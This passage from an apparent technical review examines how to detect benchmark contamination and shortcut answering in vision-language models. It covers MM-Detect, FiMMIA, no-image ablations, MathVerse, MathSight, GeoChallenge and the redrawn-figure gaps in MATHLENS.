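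Choice confusion makes questions easier by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, and it flags a model as contaminated if its score drops. On MMStar, clean models gained more than 30 points. The six contaminated LLaVA models in the main comparison also gained, by between 1 and 21 points, so the method missed all of them. On RealWorldQA, it caught five of the six LLaVA models but missed Qwen2-VL even after three epochs. The contaminated LLaVA models gained much less on MMStar than the clean one, which was a real sign of contamination, but an outsider without a clean copy for comparison would not have recognized it.

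The third method checks whether a model's text-only accuracy has risen, so it also needs a clean model for comparison. It failed to detect contamination in LLaVA after three epochs of standard fine-tuning on MMStar, because the model's text-only accuracy had fallen from 19.4% to 8.7%.

Three other methods look for memorized text. One checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark in its published order than in a shuffled order. A low p-value suggests that the model trained on the benchmark. For LLaVA on RealWorldQA, the p-value was 0.926 before contamination and between 0.927 and 0.935 afterward. It may have stayed high because fine-tuning usually shuffles the examples, leaving no fixed order to memorize. Xu and colleagues had more success with the same idea on OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, where it flagged all five models they suspected but not BLIP-2. On a third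 benchmark, PathVQA, it flagged BLIP-2 as well, probably because the published file groups related images together.

### Exposure is not the same as inflation

Deliberate contamination also shows how much a leak raises a score. Every item was leaked here, so *c* is 1 in the inflation formula, *c* × (*r* − *a*), and the rise in the original score equals *r* − *a*. LLaVA's accuracy on RealWorldQA rose from 52.1% to 56.4% after one epoch of standard fine-tuning and to 70.7% after three. The gain after one epoch was about 4 points, far less than the 48 that perfect recall would have added. The earlier estimates for MathVista assumed perfect recall, so they are probably well above the true effect for items that a model trained on only once.

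Park and colleagues also simulated a leak during pre-training by mixing RealWorldQA into the 665,000 examples of LLaVA's instruction data and training for one epoch. The test made up only about 0.1% of the mixture, which is closer to an accidental leak than training on the test alone. But instruction tuning is a late stage of LLaVA's training and far smaller than the pre-training of its encoder or language model.

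| Model | Original items correct | Edited items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean LLaVA | 229 of 440 (52.1%) | 248 of 440 (56.4%) |
| LLaVA with the simulated leak | 228 of 440 (51.8%) | 220 of 440 (50.0%) |

The method correctly flagged the second model, which had trained on every item, although its original score had not measurably risen. Detecting exposure may therefore reveal little about whether a score is inflated. The flag rests on a difference of eight questions, which is well within chance, so this result is weaker evidence for the detector than the results from heavier contamination.

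The size of the drop does not measure how much contamination inflated a score either. After three epochs of LoRA training on MMStar, LLaVA gained 16.6 points on the original items, but its accuracy on the edited items fell 31.1 points below the clean model's. Subtracting the drop from a published score would not recover the model's score without contamination.

The opposite happened when the team replaced multiple-choice questions with free-form image descriptions. After LLaVA's language model was trained for one epoch, its score rose from 72.2% to 87.7% on the images used in training and from 76.9% to 88.9% on contrasting images it had not trained on. The method didn't flag this model, which is a miss if the aim is to detect exposure. But most of the gain carried over to new images, so the model seems to have learned how to do the task, and its score was probably not inflated.

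Some detection methods can also miss a leak that others catch. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and tested a detector that checks whether a model's repeated answers become nearly identical. The detector did no better than chance, because the models had not memorized the problems well enough to repeat them. Methods that measure how much probability a model assigns to the text did detect the leak.

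Similar images can also falsely suggest exposure. Xu and colleagues compared SLAKE's scans with 1.85 million published medical figures, and the more sensitive of their two image models found a very close match for 19.8% of the scans. When they inspected the 20 scans flagged by either image model, at least 19 matched the same view of a different patient, which is familiarity rather than leakage. The medical models also didn't consistently assign higher probability to the right answers on the matched scans than on the others. A similar search for geometry figures would probably match many unrelated triangles, so someone would need to check the matches by hand.

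### MM-Detect

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-Detect, an earlier set of contamination tests for VLMs. The paper distinguishes unimodal contamination, in which the text of a test item is in the language model's pre-training data, from cross-modal contamination, in which the image and text appear together in the VLM's training data.

For multiple-choice questions, MM-Detect shuffles the options so that the right answer moves, then compares accuracy before and after. For image captions, it hides important words and checks whether the model can fill them in. It repeats this with a version of the caption that has gone through machine translation into Chinese and back. A model that can complete only the original wording has probably trained on it. In both tests, the main measure is

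Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it,

and a negative value suggests leakage.

Song and colleagues also checked their tests on contaminated models. They added 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, to the training data of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.0 points, from 61.4% to about 70.4%, and Δ fell from about zero to between −2.1 and −3.4. Δ moved in the expected direction, but accuracy on the questions with shuffled options also rose, by 5.9 points. Shuffling the options removed only about a third of the gain, so Δ greatly understates how much the model gained from training on the test.

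Some of that gain may be legitimate. When the team added 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training split instead, accuracy on the test split rose by 2.9 points. They count this as leakage, but using a training split is normal practice, and the gain could come from learning the subject or the question format.

The team then tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two multiple-choice sets and three caption sets. The clearest result was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy on ScienceQA's training questions fell 5.3 points after shuffling. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.1 points, calculated from the share of answers that flipped in each direction. Most of the other multiple-choice results are much weaker. The paper labels a drop of as little as 0.2 points, or four questions out of 2,000, "minor" leakage.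 On MMStar, which is newer, accuracy rose for most models after shuffling.

MM-Detect also counts the questions that a model answers correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. This count can be misleading because a model that guesses will often switch from right to wrong. On MMStar, fuyu-8b had the highest share of these questions, 17.7%, and was also the least accurate of the twelve models.

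To look for unimodal leakage, Song and colleagues gave MMStar questions without images to the six language models that underlie seven of the VLMs, and told the models to say when they didn't know the answer. LLaMA2-7B answered 25.6% correctly and Yi-6B 3.4%. The team takes correct answers as a sign that the text had leaked, but LLaMA2-7B's score is about what guessing among four options would produce. A separate check suggested that the instruction suppresses lucky guesses, but a model that ignored it and guessed would get a similar score.

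Park and colleagues say MM-Detect fails all three of their requirements. They argue that damaged images or biased sampling could cause the drops in accuracy. But they report no results for MM-Detect, and they describe one of its tests as masking images when it masks words in captions. Their results for option rotation do support part of the criticism, since a model that has learned an answer's content can pass either test. Song and colleagues themselves acknowledge that MM-Detect can miss contamination in models that generalize well or that had shuffled options in training.

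### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular item was in a model's training data. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) uses it to protect MERA Multi, a Russian test suite with 18 tasks in images, audio and video. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) describes the method in detail.

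The team starts with two copies of a model and fine-tunes one on test items. For each item, the software makes 24 altered versions of the text by masking, deleting, duplicating or swapping words, and leaves the image unchanged. It then measures each copy's loss on the original and altered versions. Loss is higher when a text is less predictable to the model, so a model trained on the exact wording should have a much lower loss on the original than on the altered versions. A small neural network learns to recognize this pattern and can then estimate how likely it is that an item was in another model's training data.

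The average AUC for images was 88.7%. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a leak than to one without, so 50% is chance. Performance varied when the detector was used on another model. After training on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it reached an AUC of 96.2% on that model but only 65.8% on Gemma-3-4B. All the leaks came from LoRA fine-tuning, and Emelyanov and colleagues warn that results may differ for leaks during pre-training.

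They also compared their detector, FiMMIA, with MM-Detect on English datasets. They report that the two agree almost entirely, but the published results don't support this. MM-Detect found a negative Δ in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and FiMMIA flagged more than 10% of the items in only two of those four. FiMMIA also flagged more than 10% in three combinations where Δ was positive.

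Results from ordinary training are less encouraging. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM entirely on public data, so they knew which images it had used. For each of three training stages, they collected 1,000 of those images and 1,000 similar ones that the model had not trained on. Existing membership tests did about as well as chance at telling the two groups apart. These methods had looked successful on an older collection because its two groups of images came from different periods or sources. A classifier that used only the images, without access to the VLM, separated the two groups in one part of that collection with an AUC of 94.9%.

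FiMMIA avoids this problem by splitting each dataset at random. The results may instead differ because of how strongly the models were exposed to the data, since fine-tuning on a small test leaves a much clearer trace than training on one image among millions or billions. Later training can weaken the trace further. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback can erase the signals in a model's probabilities that such detectors need.

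### Applying these methods to geometry

None of these experiments measured leakage on a geometry benchmark. MMStar and RealWorldQA are general visual tests. Park and colleagues included MathVista as one of six benchmarks in a training mixture, but they did not edit its images or report scores on it. MERA Multi includes a set of visual math questions, but the FiMMIA results are averaged across that set and the other image tasks.

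Some of the methods would probably work worse on geometry. A model that has memorized 22.4 as the perimeter of JKLM can choose it whichever letter it appears under, so shuffling the options would reveal little. Choice confusion would make the problem easier only if the new options were obviously wrong, and a length from another problem may look plausible. FiMMIA alters only the text, and "Find the perimeter of parallelogram JKLM" has few words to alter. FiMMIA also needs the model's loss, which companies rarely provide. Geometry training sets also contain many reworded problems, and *DVD* (2026), a paper on detecting reworded leaks, reports that detectors relying on predictability become much weaker once the wording changes.

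Editing the figure is more promising, though probably not with an image generator. Park and colleagues note that these tools struggle with text and complex geometry, both of which must be correct in a diagram. Drawing software could make the change precisely. If the labels in JKLM become 8, 14.4 and 12 instead of 4, 7.2 and 6, the shape stays the same and the correct option changes from 22.4 to 44.8. A model that reads the figure should choose 44.8, while one that recalls the old item may not.

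A strong model might have trained on the original problem and still solve the edited version. This is more likely with current models, which are far stronger than the seven-billion-parameter ones in these experiments. A small drop in accuracy would show that they don't depend on the memorized answer, but not that they had never trained on the problem.

The builders of a geometry benchmark could calibrate such a test before release by training two copies of an open model for equally long, one on the benchmark and the other on different problems drawn in the same style. Both copies would be familiar with the style, but only the first would have trained on the benchmark items. The first copy's advantage on the original problems would estimate *r* − *a*, and the two copies' results on the edited figures would show whether the detector can distinguish leakage from familiarity.

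## Removing the diagram

The simplest check on a visual math problem is to ask the question without its figure. If the problem depends on the figure, a model should do no better than chance. Chance is 1/*k* for a question with *k* options, and close to zero for a question with a numerical answer and no options. The check requires only a second run of the benchmark, not access to the model's training data.

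The way an evaluator removes the figure and words the prompt can change the result. Some VLMs need an image with every question, so *HumanVQA* (2026), a study using general visual questions, gave those models a plain gray one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1 without images on three general and biomedical benchmarks. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Gemini 3 Pro, also without images, scored higher on two of these benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. A test builder who wants to find every weak item should therefore keep the usual prompt and not mention the missing figure.

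### Four explanations for a correct answer

Suppose that a model gets the question about parallelogram JKLM and its four options, but not the diagram, and correctly chooses 22.4. One such answer means little, since a guess would be right a quarter of the time. If the model beats chance across a whole benchmark, there are four likely explanations:

| Explanation | How it could apply to JKLM | Follow-up test |
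|---|---|---|
| Redundant text | The question also gives LK = 7.2 and ML = 4 | Delete those facts and ask again without the figure |
| Guessing among options | 22.4 is half of one option and twice another | Remove the options and ask for a number |
| Remembered item | The model trained on this question and its answer | Rename the parallelogram PQRS and ask again |
| Typical value | Textbook problems of this kind often have answers near 20 | Write similar problems with unusual answers |

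Renaming works as a test because, without a figure, the letters carry no mathematical information. A model that chooses 22.4 for JKLM but not for PQRS has probably trained on the original. A model that trained on the original may still choose 22.4 for both, however, because it may also recognize the item from its options.

Another way to detect guessing is to delete the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish visual benchmark, includes a condition where models get the image and answer options but no question. A model that still picks the right option is not solving the problem. Deleting the image as well would show how much the options alone reveal.

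Memory and typical values are harder to tell apart, because both come from training. Asadi and colleagues separated them on ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a small text-only language model, released about nine months before the benchmark, on 100,000 of the public training questions without the X-rays. On a private test set, it outscored every frontier VLM they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had not trained on the private questions, so it must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers go together. The same experiment would work on a geometry dataset with a training split, provided that no diagram or near copy appears in both the training and test sets.

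### How MathVerse moves information into the figure

Visual question answering had this problem before visual mathematics did. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that models could answer many questions in early datasets from language patterns alone, and that researchers responded in 2017 and 2018 with rebalanced test sets. In geometry, 80.5% of GEOS problems can be solved without the diagram, compared with less than 1% of Geometry3K problems. These figures must describe whether the text determines the answer, not how often a model is right, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy on Geometry3K. The text in Geometry3K is so rarely enough because most of the information is in the diagrams. In the formal annotations by Lu and colleagues, 27,213 statements come from the diagrams and 6,293 from the text, so the diagrams supply about 81% of the total.

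MathVerse makes this division of information something that a tester can vary. Zhang and colleagues sort the contents of a question into three kinds. *Descriptive information* is plainly visible in the figure, such as the fact that a point lies on side ML. An *implicit property* takes more careful looking, such as two lines being perpendicular. An *essential condition* is a measurement or formula needed for the answer, such as ML = 4. The six versions of each problem divide this information as follows:

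| Version | In the text | In the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Description, properties, conditions, question | Original diagram |
| Text-lite | Properties, conditions, question | Original diagram |
| Text-only | Description, properties, conditions, question | No figure |
| Vision-intensive | Conditions, question | Original diagram |
| Vision-dominant | Properties, question | Diagram with the conditions added |
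| Vision-only | Almost nothing | Diagram with everything else written on it |

The answer is the same in all six, so a difference in accuracy should come from where the information is. These are some of the 2024 results, as percentages of correct final answers:

| | Text-dominant | Text-only | Vision-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2 | 41.7 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4V | 54.7 | 48.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 26.3 | 27.3 | 22.2 |
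| Qwen-VL-Max | 30.7 | 28.9 | 21.4 |
| Random guessing | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

People's scores fell by 30 points without the diagram and by fewer than 5 when all the information was in the diagram. GPT-4V's scores fell by 6 and 23 points under the same conditions. GPT-4, given only the text, scored 46.5% on the full version and 20.7% on the text-lite version, which leaves out sentences describing what is visible in the diagram.

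The MathVerse paper became known for a stronger claim, that some models score over 5 points higher without the diagram. Those models, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, gained on a composite score that gives 70% weight to GPT-4V's grades for the solution steps and 30% to the final answer. On final answers alone, Qwen-VL-Max did 1.8 points worse without the diagram, and InternLM-XComposer2 did 5.8 points worse, falling from 22.3% to 16.5%. The results support the view that these models depended heavily on text, but not that diagrams lowered their accuracy.

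MathVerse also has limits as a control for leakage. A model that has memorized the answer to one of the reused GeoQA problems could give that answer on any version of the problem. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) adds that the text descriptions are incomplete, so a solver sometimes needs the diagram for missing facts. A wrong answer on the text-only version may therefore mean that the text lacked necessary information, which probably explains part of the drop in people's scores.

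### Private problems with three kinds of figure

In *MathSight*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reduced the risk of leakage by taking problems from a company's unpublished documents. They screened more than 20,000 files and kept 661 university-level problems with figures, 82% of them in calculus. Five graduate students redrew every figure by hand. The team also printed and photographed the originals, which gave three versions of each figure.

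Accuracy changed little between versions. GPT-5 scored 45.4% with the original figures, 41.5% with the hand-drawn ones and 40.9% with the photographs. Twelve of the fourteen models did slightly better on the photographs than on the originals. On 82% of the problems, GPT-5 was right on all three versions or wrong on all three.

This could mean that the models read figures equally well in any style, which would be evidence against a familiarity effect. But a model that ignores the figure would also be unaffected by its style. The no-image condition should decide between these readings, and here the results are strange:

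| Condition | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| VLM with the original figure | 40.9% | 33.7% |
| VLM without a figure | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Language model with a caption of the figure | 28.7% | 25.4% |
| Language model with the question only | 24.1% | 24.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that images can act as noise and that multimodal training gives a VLM useful knowledge even when no image is present. Neither idea easily explains why a 3-billion-parameter model given only the text beat GPT-5, which also had the figures, by 16 points, or why it beat the corresponding language model by 37 points on what should have been the same input. A difference in prompting or grading between the conditions seems more likely, although the paper does not identify one.

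MathSight ran the no-image condition only on Qwen models, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The paper also concludes that figures matter less as problems get harder, but 603 of its 661 problems are at graduate level, which leaves few easier ones for comparison. The design is still useful because its private problems make it less likely that models answer from memory, though the same exercises may exist elsewhere. It also includes a no-image run, without which a comparison of figure styles can't be interpreted.

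### When the text already describes the whole figure

In some benchmarks the diagram is redundant by design. *GeoChallenge* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents GeoChallenge-90K, a set of 90,279 geometry proof problems generated by software. The software adds points and lines step by step, and AlphaGeometry, a system for proving geometry theorems, finds what follows from them. Each problem has a written description, a matching diagram and four possible conclusions, at least one of them true. A solver gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set, so random guessing succeeds 1 time in 16, or 6.25%.

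The team tested models on a subset of 908 problems, with and without the diagrams:

| | With diagram | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 42.9% |
| o3 | 67.8% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.6% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 14.0% |

Removing the diagram lowered people's scores by 52 points and most models' scores by 4 to 6. The paper describes this as weak visual reliance by the models, which is accurate but not necessarily a fault, because the written description contains every condition needed for the proof. Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, which cannot process diagrams, scored 75.6%, while GPT-5-nano, the best VLM tested, scored 75.9% with diagrams. Memorization is an unlikely explanation because the problems are newly generated, and the options are hard to guess. The models were probably reasoning from the text, which is a different skill from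 reading diagrams.

Much of the drop in human accuracy without the diagram may come from lost time. The two testers, both with graduate-level mathematics, had three minutes per problem. The percentages are consistent with 108 correct answers out of 114 with the diagram and 48 out of 112 without it. Zhang and colleagues note that people can often judge a conclusion by looking at the diagram, without a full proof. A tester who has only the text must first draw the figure, and three minutes is short for problems whose proofs average nearly 17 steps.

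Two of the model results are uncertain. The published text-only scores for o3-mini match o3's scores with diagrams in every column, so one of these rows is probably a copying error. Gemini 3 Pro's gain without diagrams may have little to do with vision. With diagrams, it judged only 43.2% of individual options correctly, below the 46.9% listed for random answers, which suggests that many of its responses were missing or unfinished.

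### Filtering items with a model

Benchmark developers can also use a no-image run to remove weak items before release. Chung and colleagues did this for MATHLENS-NS, a small companion to their geometry benchmark MATHLENS. In the main benchmark, software drops from each question any fact that the diagram also gives. MATHLENS-NS takes non-geometry multiple-choice problems from six existing datasets, including MathVista and MMMU-Pro. These problems have no formal description for the software to work from, so the team had to filter them.

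They started with about 2,000 problems and gave each to Gemini 2.5 Flash in three conditions, collecting eight answers per condition:

1. **Text without the image.** The problem stays only if accuracy is no higher than 1/*k*. With four options, that means at most two correct answers out of eight.
2. **Text and image, with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off.** The problem stays only if accuracy is below chance, which removes items that need little reasoning.
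3. **Text and image, with reasoning on.** The problem stays only if at least one of the eight answers is correct, which removes items that may be unsolvable.

The team then removed problems with similar images, and annotators solved the rest independently to confirm that each had one clear answer. This left 200. During annotation, they discarded problems whose visual information they could not write down completely and unambiguously, which left 107.

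Eight answers are few for judging a single problem. If a four-option problem needs its image and the model guesses independently each time, the chance of at most two correct guesses is 68%, so the first condition would discard about a third of such good problems by chance. If the text gives away enough for the model to be right half the time, that weak problem would still pass with a probability of 37/256, or 14%. More answers per problem would reduce both errors if the guesses are independent, but a model often repeats the same guess, and then extra answers add little.

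The filter is also specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another model may answer some of the remaining problems without the image by using a fact, or a pattern in the options, that Gemini did not use. The second condition adds another bias by selecting problems that Gemini gets wrong without reasoning. Gemini's scores without reasoning on MATHLENS-NS are therefore low by design, and comparing them with other models' scores would be unfair.

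Using several models helps with the first problem. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) filtered 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, including MathVista and MathVision, with five models from different companies. Each model answered every item eight times without the image. The filter removed the 40.7% of items on which average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. The 50% limit is much looser than the 1/*k* rule. It keeps a four-option question that the models answer correctly 45% of the time, although that is almost twice chance. The five models were also mostly their companies' smaller ones, so stronger models may find shortcuts that these missed.

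A very strict rule can remove many questions that have no shortcut. Asadi and colleagues remove any question that at least one of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. Applied to MMMU-Pro with three models, this rule removed 75% of the questions, leaving 428 of 1,730. But three models guessing independently among four options would remove 58% (1 − 0.75³) of a benchmark even if none of its questions had a shortcut. The 75% cut therefore greatly overstates how many questions had a shortcut, and adding models would make this worse. The result also depends on which models are used. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that for 46.1% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models was right without the image. Leaving out a single model lowered this to between 38.3% and 45.6%, depending on the model.

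Filters also go out of date. MMMU-Pro removed questions that language models could solve from the text alone, yet GPT-5.1 later answered 48% of the remaining questions correctly without images. Newer models may reason better from partial information, or the questions may have entered their training data after publication. A no-image run cannot distinguish these causes, but either is a reason to repeat the filter with current models.

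Asadi and colleagues also report that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. These percentages are not corrected for guessing. A model that scores 75% on four-option questions with the images would keep a third of that accuracy by guessing at random without them. The result also doesn't mean that current VLMs ignore images, since GPT-6-Luna's accuracy in *HumanVQA* fell from 88.4% to 54.3% without them.

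### What failure without the figure leaves open

When a model reliably answers an item without its figure, the item is a poor test of diagram reading for that model, whichever of the four explanations is right. Failure without the figure is harder to interpret, because a VLM is usually trained on the figure and question together and may associate the answer more strongly with the picture than with the words. It might fail to recall 22.4 from "Find the perimeter of parallelogram JKLM" alone, but recall it when the textbook figure is included. In the contamination experiment by Park and colleagues, one version of LLaVA did worse on text alone after training on the test, even though its score with the images rose.

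A filter based on text-only accuracy would keep such an item and classify it as requiring vision. When the model then answered correctly with the figure, it would seem to have read the diagram. To test for a remembered image, an evaluator has to keep a figure in the prompt and change what it shows, as Park and colleagues did.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind. The researchers edited 800 benchmark images, 200 each from MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro, so that the same question had a different answer. Models from the Qwen, Kimi and ERNIE families then answered each question separately for the original and edited images. Their accuracy on the two versions differed by 0.1 to 6.3 points. If these models had relied mainly on remembered answers, they should have done far worse on the edited images. Memory could still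 have a smaller effect, since an edit can make a problem easier as well as harder. The edited images also keep the layout and style of the originals, so any advantage from a familiar-looking figure would apply to both.

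## Redrawing the same problem

The most direct way to test for that advantage is to redraw the figure and keep the facts, question and answer the same. The original-redrawn gap is a model's accuracy on the source figures minus its accuracy on the redrawn ones. A positive gap means that something about the source figures helped the model, possibly a familiar style, a memory of a particular figure, or a clearer drawing. The gap does not detect answers that a model recalls from the wording of the question, because those should raise both scores about equally.

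The most detailed data come from MATHLENS, the benchmark by Chung and colleagues, which has 926 geometry problems with both kinds of figure.

### From a list of facts to a new figure

Chung and colleagues began with FormalGeo-7K, which describes each problem in formal statements called predicates. Parallelogram JKLM can illustrate the steps because FormalGeo-7K draws on Geometry3K, though this parallelogram may not be among the 926 problems. N is the point where the perpendicular from J meets the bottom side. The facts are that JKLM is a parallelogram, ML is 4, LK is 7.2, JN is 6, and JN is perpendicular to ML.

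Software turns each fact into equations for the coordinates of the points. If segments AB and BC are perpendicular, the equation is

(xA − xB)(xC − xB) + (yA − yB)(yC − yB) = 0.

The left side is the dot product of the arrows from B to A and from B to C, which is zero when the arrows form a right angle. For the height of the parallelogram, A is J, B is N and C is M. With M at (0, 0), N at (3.98, 0) and J at (3.98, 6), the left side is 0 × (−3.98) + 6 × 0 = 0.

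A numerical solver then looks for coordinates that satisfy all the equations. It starts from random positions and moves the points until the error is as small as possible. If ten attempts fail, the software drops the problem. Otherwise, a plotting program draws the points, segments, arcs and labels.

A figure can satisfy every equation and still be useless. The perpendicularity equation also holds when A and B are the same point, so unless another fact keeps them apart, the solver may shrink the segment between them to a point. In JKLM, the slanted side is 7.2 and the height is 6, so N must be √(7.2² − 6²) = 3.98 from M. The bottom side is 4 long, so in a drawing to scale the height would meet it 0.02 from corner L, and the labels would overlap. A textbook illustrator can avoid this by not drawing to scale.

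Two members of the team therefore checked every candidate by hand, and only 56.0% passed. Another 23.3% had an invalid redrawn figure, and 18.2% had one that was hard to read. The rest failed because of an edited figure or a faulty question. The team removed a problem if any of its figures was bad or if either checker gave a wrong answer. The two checkers agreed on 95.8% of their pass-or-fail decisions.

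*Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch* (2026), which generates geometry problems with a program, reports the same difficulty as MATHLENS. Some of its figures have severe overlaps or nearly collapsed shapes, and its pipeline discards them.

### Six edits to the redrawn figure

Each MATHLENS problem comes with the source figure, the redrawn figure and six edited versions of the redrawn one. None of the edits changes the mathematics. The table shows the accuracy of three models, in percent. Vision-R1 is a reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

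| Figure | Change | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Vision-R1 after RL | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn | None | 33.2 | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Flip | Mirror image, with readable labels | 30.6 | 36.6 | 61.7 |
| Rotate | Turned, with upright labels | 31.4 | 37.8 | 62.9 |
| Rename | New letters for the points | 29.4 | 34.2 | 57.8 |
| Merge | A second problem's figure alongside | 26.9 | 30.6 | 55.8 |
| Add lines | 1–3 random lines between existing points | 26.1 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
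| Add shapes | 1–3 random triangles or quadrilaterals | 28.1 | 31.5 | 49.9 |

Flipping and rotating the redrawn figures did not hurt Vision-R1 or o3, but this is only weak evidence against a familiarity effect. Textbook parallelograms usually rest on a horizontal side, whereas the solver starts from random positions, so many redrawn figures are probably at odd angles already and turning them again makes them no less familiar. Rotating the *source* figures would be a better test, but MATHLENS doesn't include it.

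Extra lines and shapes lowered o3's accuracy the most, by 9.5 and 11.5 points. Clutter makes a figure harder to read, and a random line between two labeled points can suggest a relation that is not part of the problem. A change in the picture can therefore lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to what a model trained on.

Renaming the points in a figure is also a partial check for leakage. All 19 model versions with published results scored lower after renaming, with drops of 0.1 to 4.3 points. The models may have associated some answers with the old letters, or the new letters may have been harder to match between question and figure. Most of the drops are small enough that each could be due to chance. Because all the models answered the same problems, the 19 drops are also much weaker evidence than drops in 19 separate experiments would be.

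### Accuracy on source and redrawn figures

The next table compares the two main kinds of figure. It also shows each model's score when a complete written description replaced the figure, which tests reasoning without reading a drawing. Values are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Written description | Source figure | Redrawn figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
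| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9 | 34.7 | 33.2 | 1.5 |
| Vision-R1 after SFT | 35.2 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 7.5 |
| Vision-R1 after RL | 48.6 | 44.5 | 36.0 | 8.5 |
| OVR after text-only SFT | 66.2 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 |
| OVR after RL | 70.4 | 49.8 | 43.7 | 6.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Base | 40.0 | 44.6 | 44.7 | −0.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 69.2 | 65.8 | 59.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 40.7 | 39.1 | 1.6 |
| o3 | 74.5 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 5.4 |
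| Claude 4 Sonnet without thinking | 75.1 | 60.7 | 61.2 | −0.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 84.1 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 1.2 |

OVR (Open Vision Reasoner) is another model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its developers fine-tuned it on written problems before using RL with images.

If we treat the two scores in each row as independent, the gap between them has a standard error of a little over 2 points. The true error is probably smaller because both scores come from the same problems, but calculating it requires a paired test on the individual answers. Gaps of 5 points or more are therefore unlikely to be chance, while gaps below 2 are indistinguishable from zero. Vision-R1's scores carry some extra uncertainty because Chung and colleagues sampled its answers at random to stop it from repeating itself endlessly, so another run would give slightly different scores.

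All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of how large the gap is in the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Subtracting the base model's gap

Vision-R1 after SFT has a gap of 7.5 points, and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has a gap of 1.5. Subtracting one from the other gives

excess gap = (34.3 − 26.8) − (34.7 − 33.2) = 7.5 − 1.5 = 6.0 points.

The subtraction removes anything that affects both models equally. If poor labels in the redrawn figures lower each model's score by 1.5 points, that loss cancels out. The subtraction also removes the effect of any familiarity with textbook figures that the base model had and fine-tuning left unchanged. The 6.0-point difference arose during fine-tuning.

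SFT lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on the source figures and by 6.4 on the redrawn ones. The gap grew because the model got worse at redrawn figures, and a benchmark with only source figures would have shown almost no change. R1-Onevision-7B, a different model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shows the same pattern. Multimodal SFT raised its accuracy on source figures by 0.7 points and lowered it on redrawn ones by 3.4, an excess gap of 4.1 points.

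The subtraction does not remove an effect that is larger for one of the models. SFT may have damaged Vision-R1's general ability to read figures, and this damage may lower its accuracy more on the redrawn figures if they are harder to read. Chung and colleagues found that most kinds of training improved accuracy on simple questions about what a figure shows, but multimodal SFT did not. A copy fine-tuned on unrelated images would help separate general damage from familiarity, as it would for the deliberately contaminated models.

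The calculation isn't possible for o3 or Claude. The MATHLENS results pair o3 with GPT-4o, but these are separate commercial products rather than one model before and after a known training step.

### Better consistency with a larger gap

RL appears to have made Vision-R1 more robust in one sense. Chung and colleagues define consistency as the probability that a model gives the same answer to two versions of a problem with different figures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 31.0%, while Vision-R1 scored 21.1% after SFT and 39.4% after RL. The team concludes that RL improves robustness to changes in the diagram.

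Over the same RL stage, Vision-R1's original-redrawn gap grew from 7.5 to 8.5 points. Consistency can rise while this gap grows because seven of the eight figures for each problem come from the same drawing software. A model can become more stable across those drawings and still do better on textbook figures. Consistency also tends to rise with accuracy, since two correct answers always agree, and Vision-R1's average accuracy on the six edits rose from 23.4% to 34.0%.

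RL raised accuracy by 10.2 points on source figures and 9.2 on redrawn ones. The one-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so RL left the gap from SFT in place. Compared with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the final model gained 9.7 points on written descriptions, 9.8 on source figures and only 2.8 on redrawn figures. Its improvement in reasoning carried over almost completely to source figures, but much less to redrawn ones.

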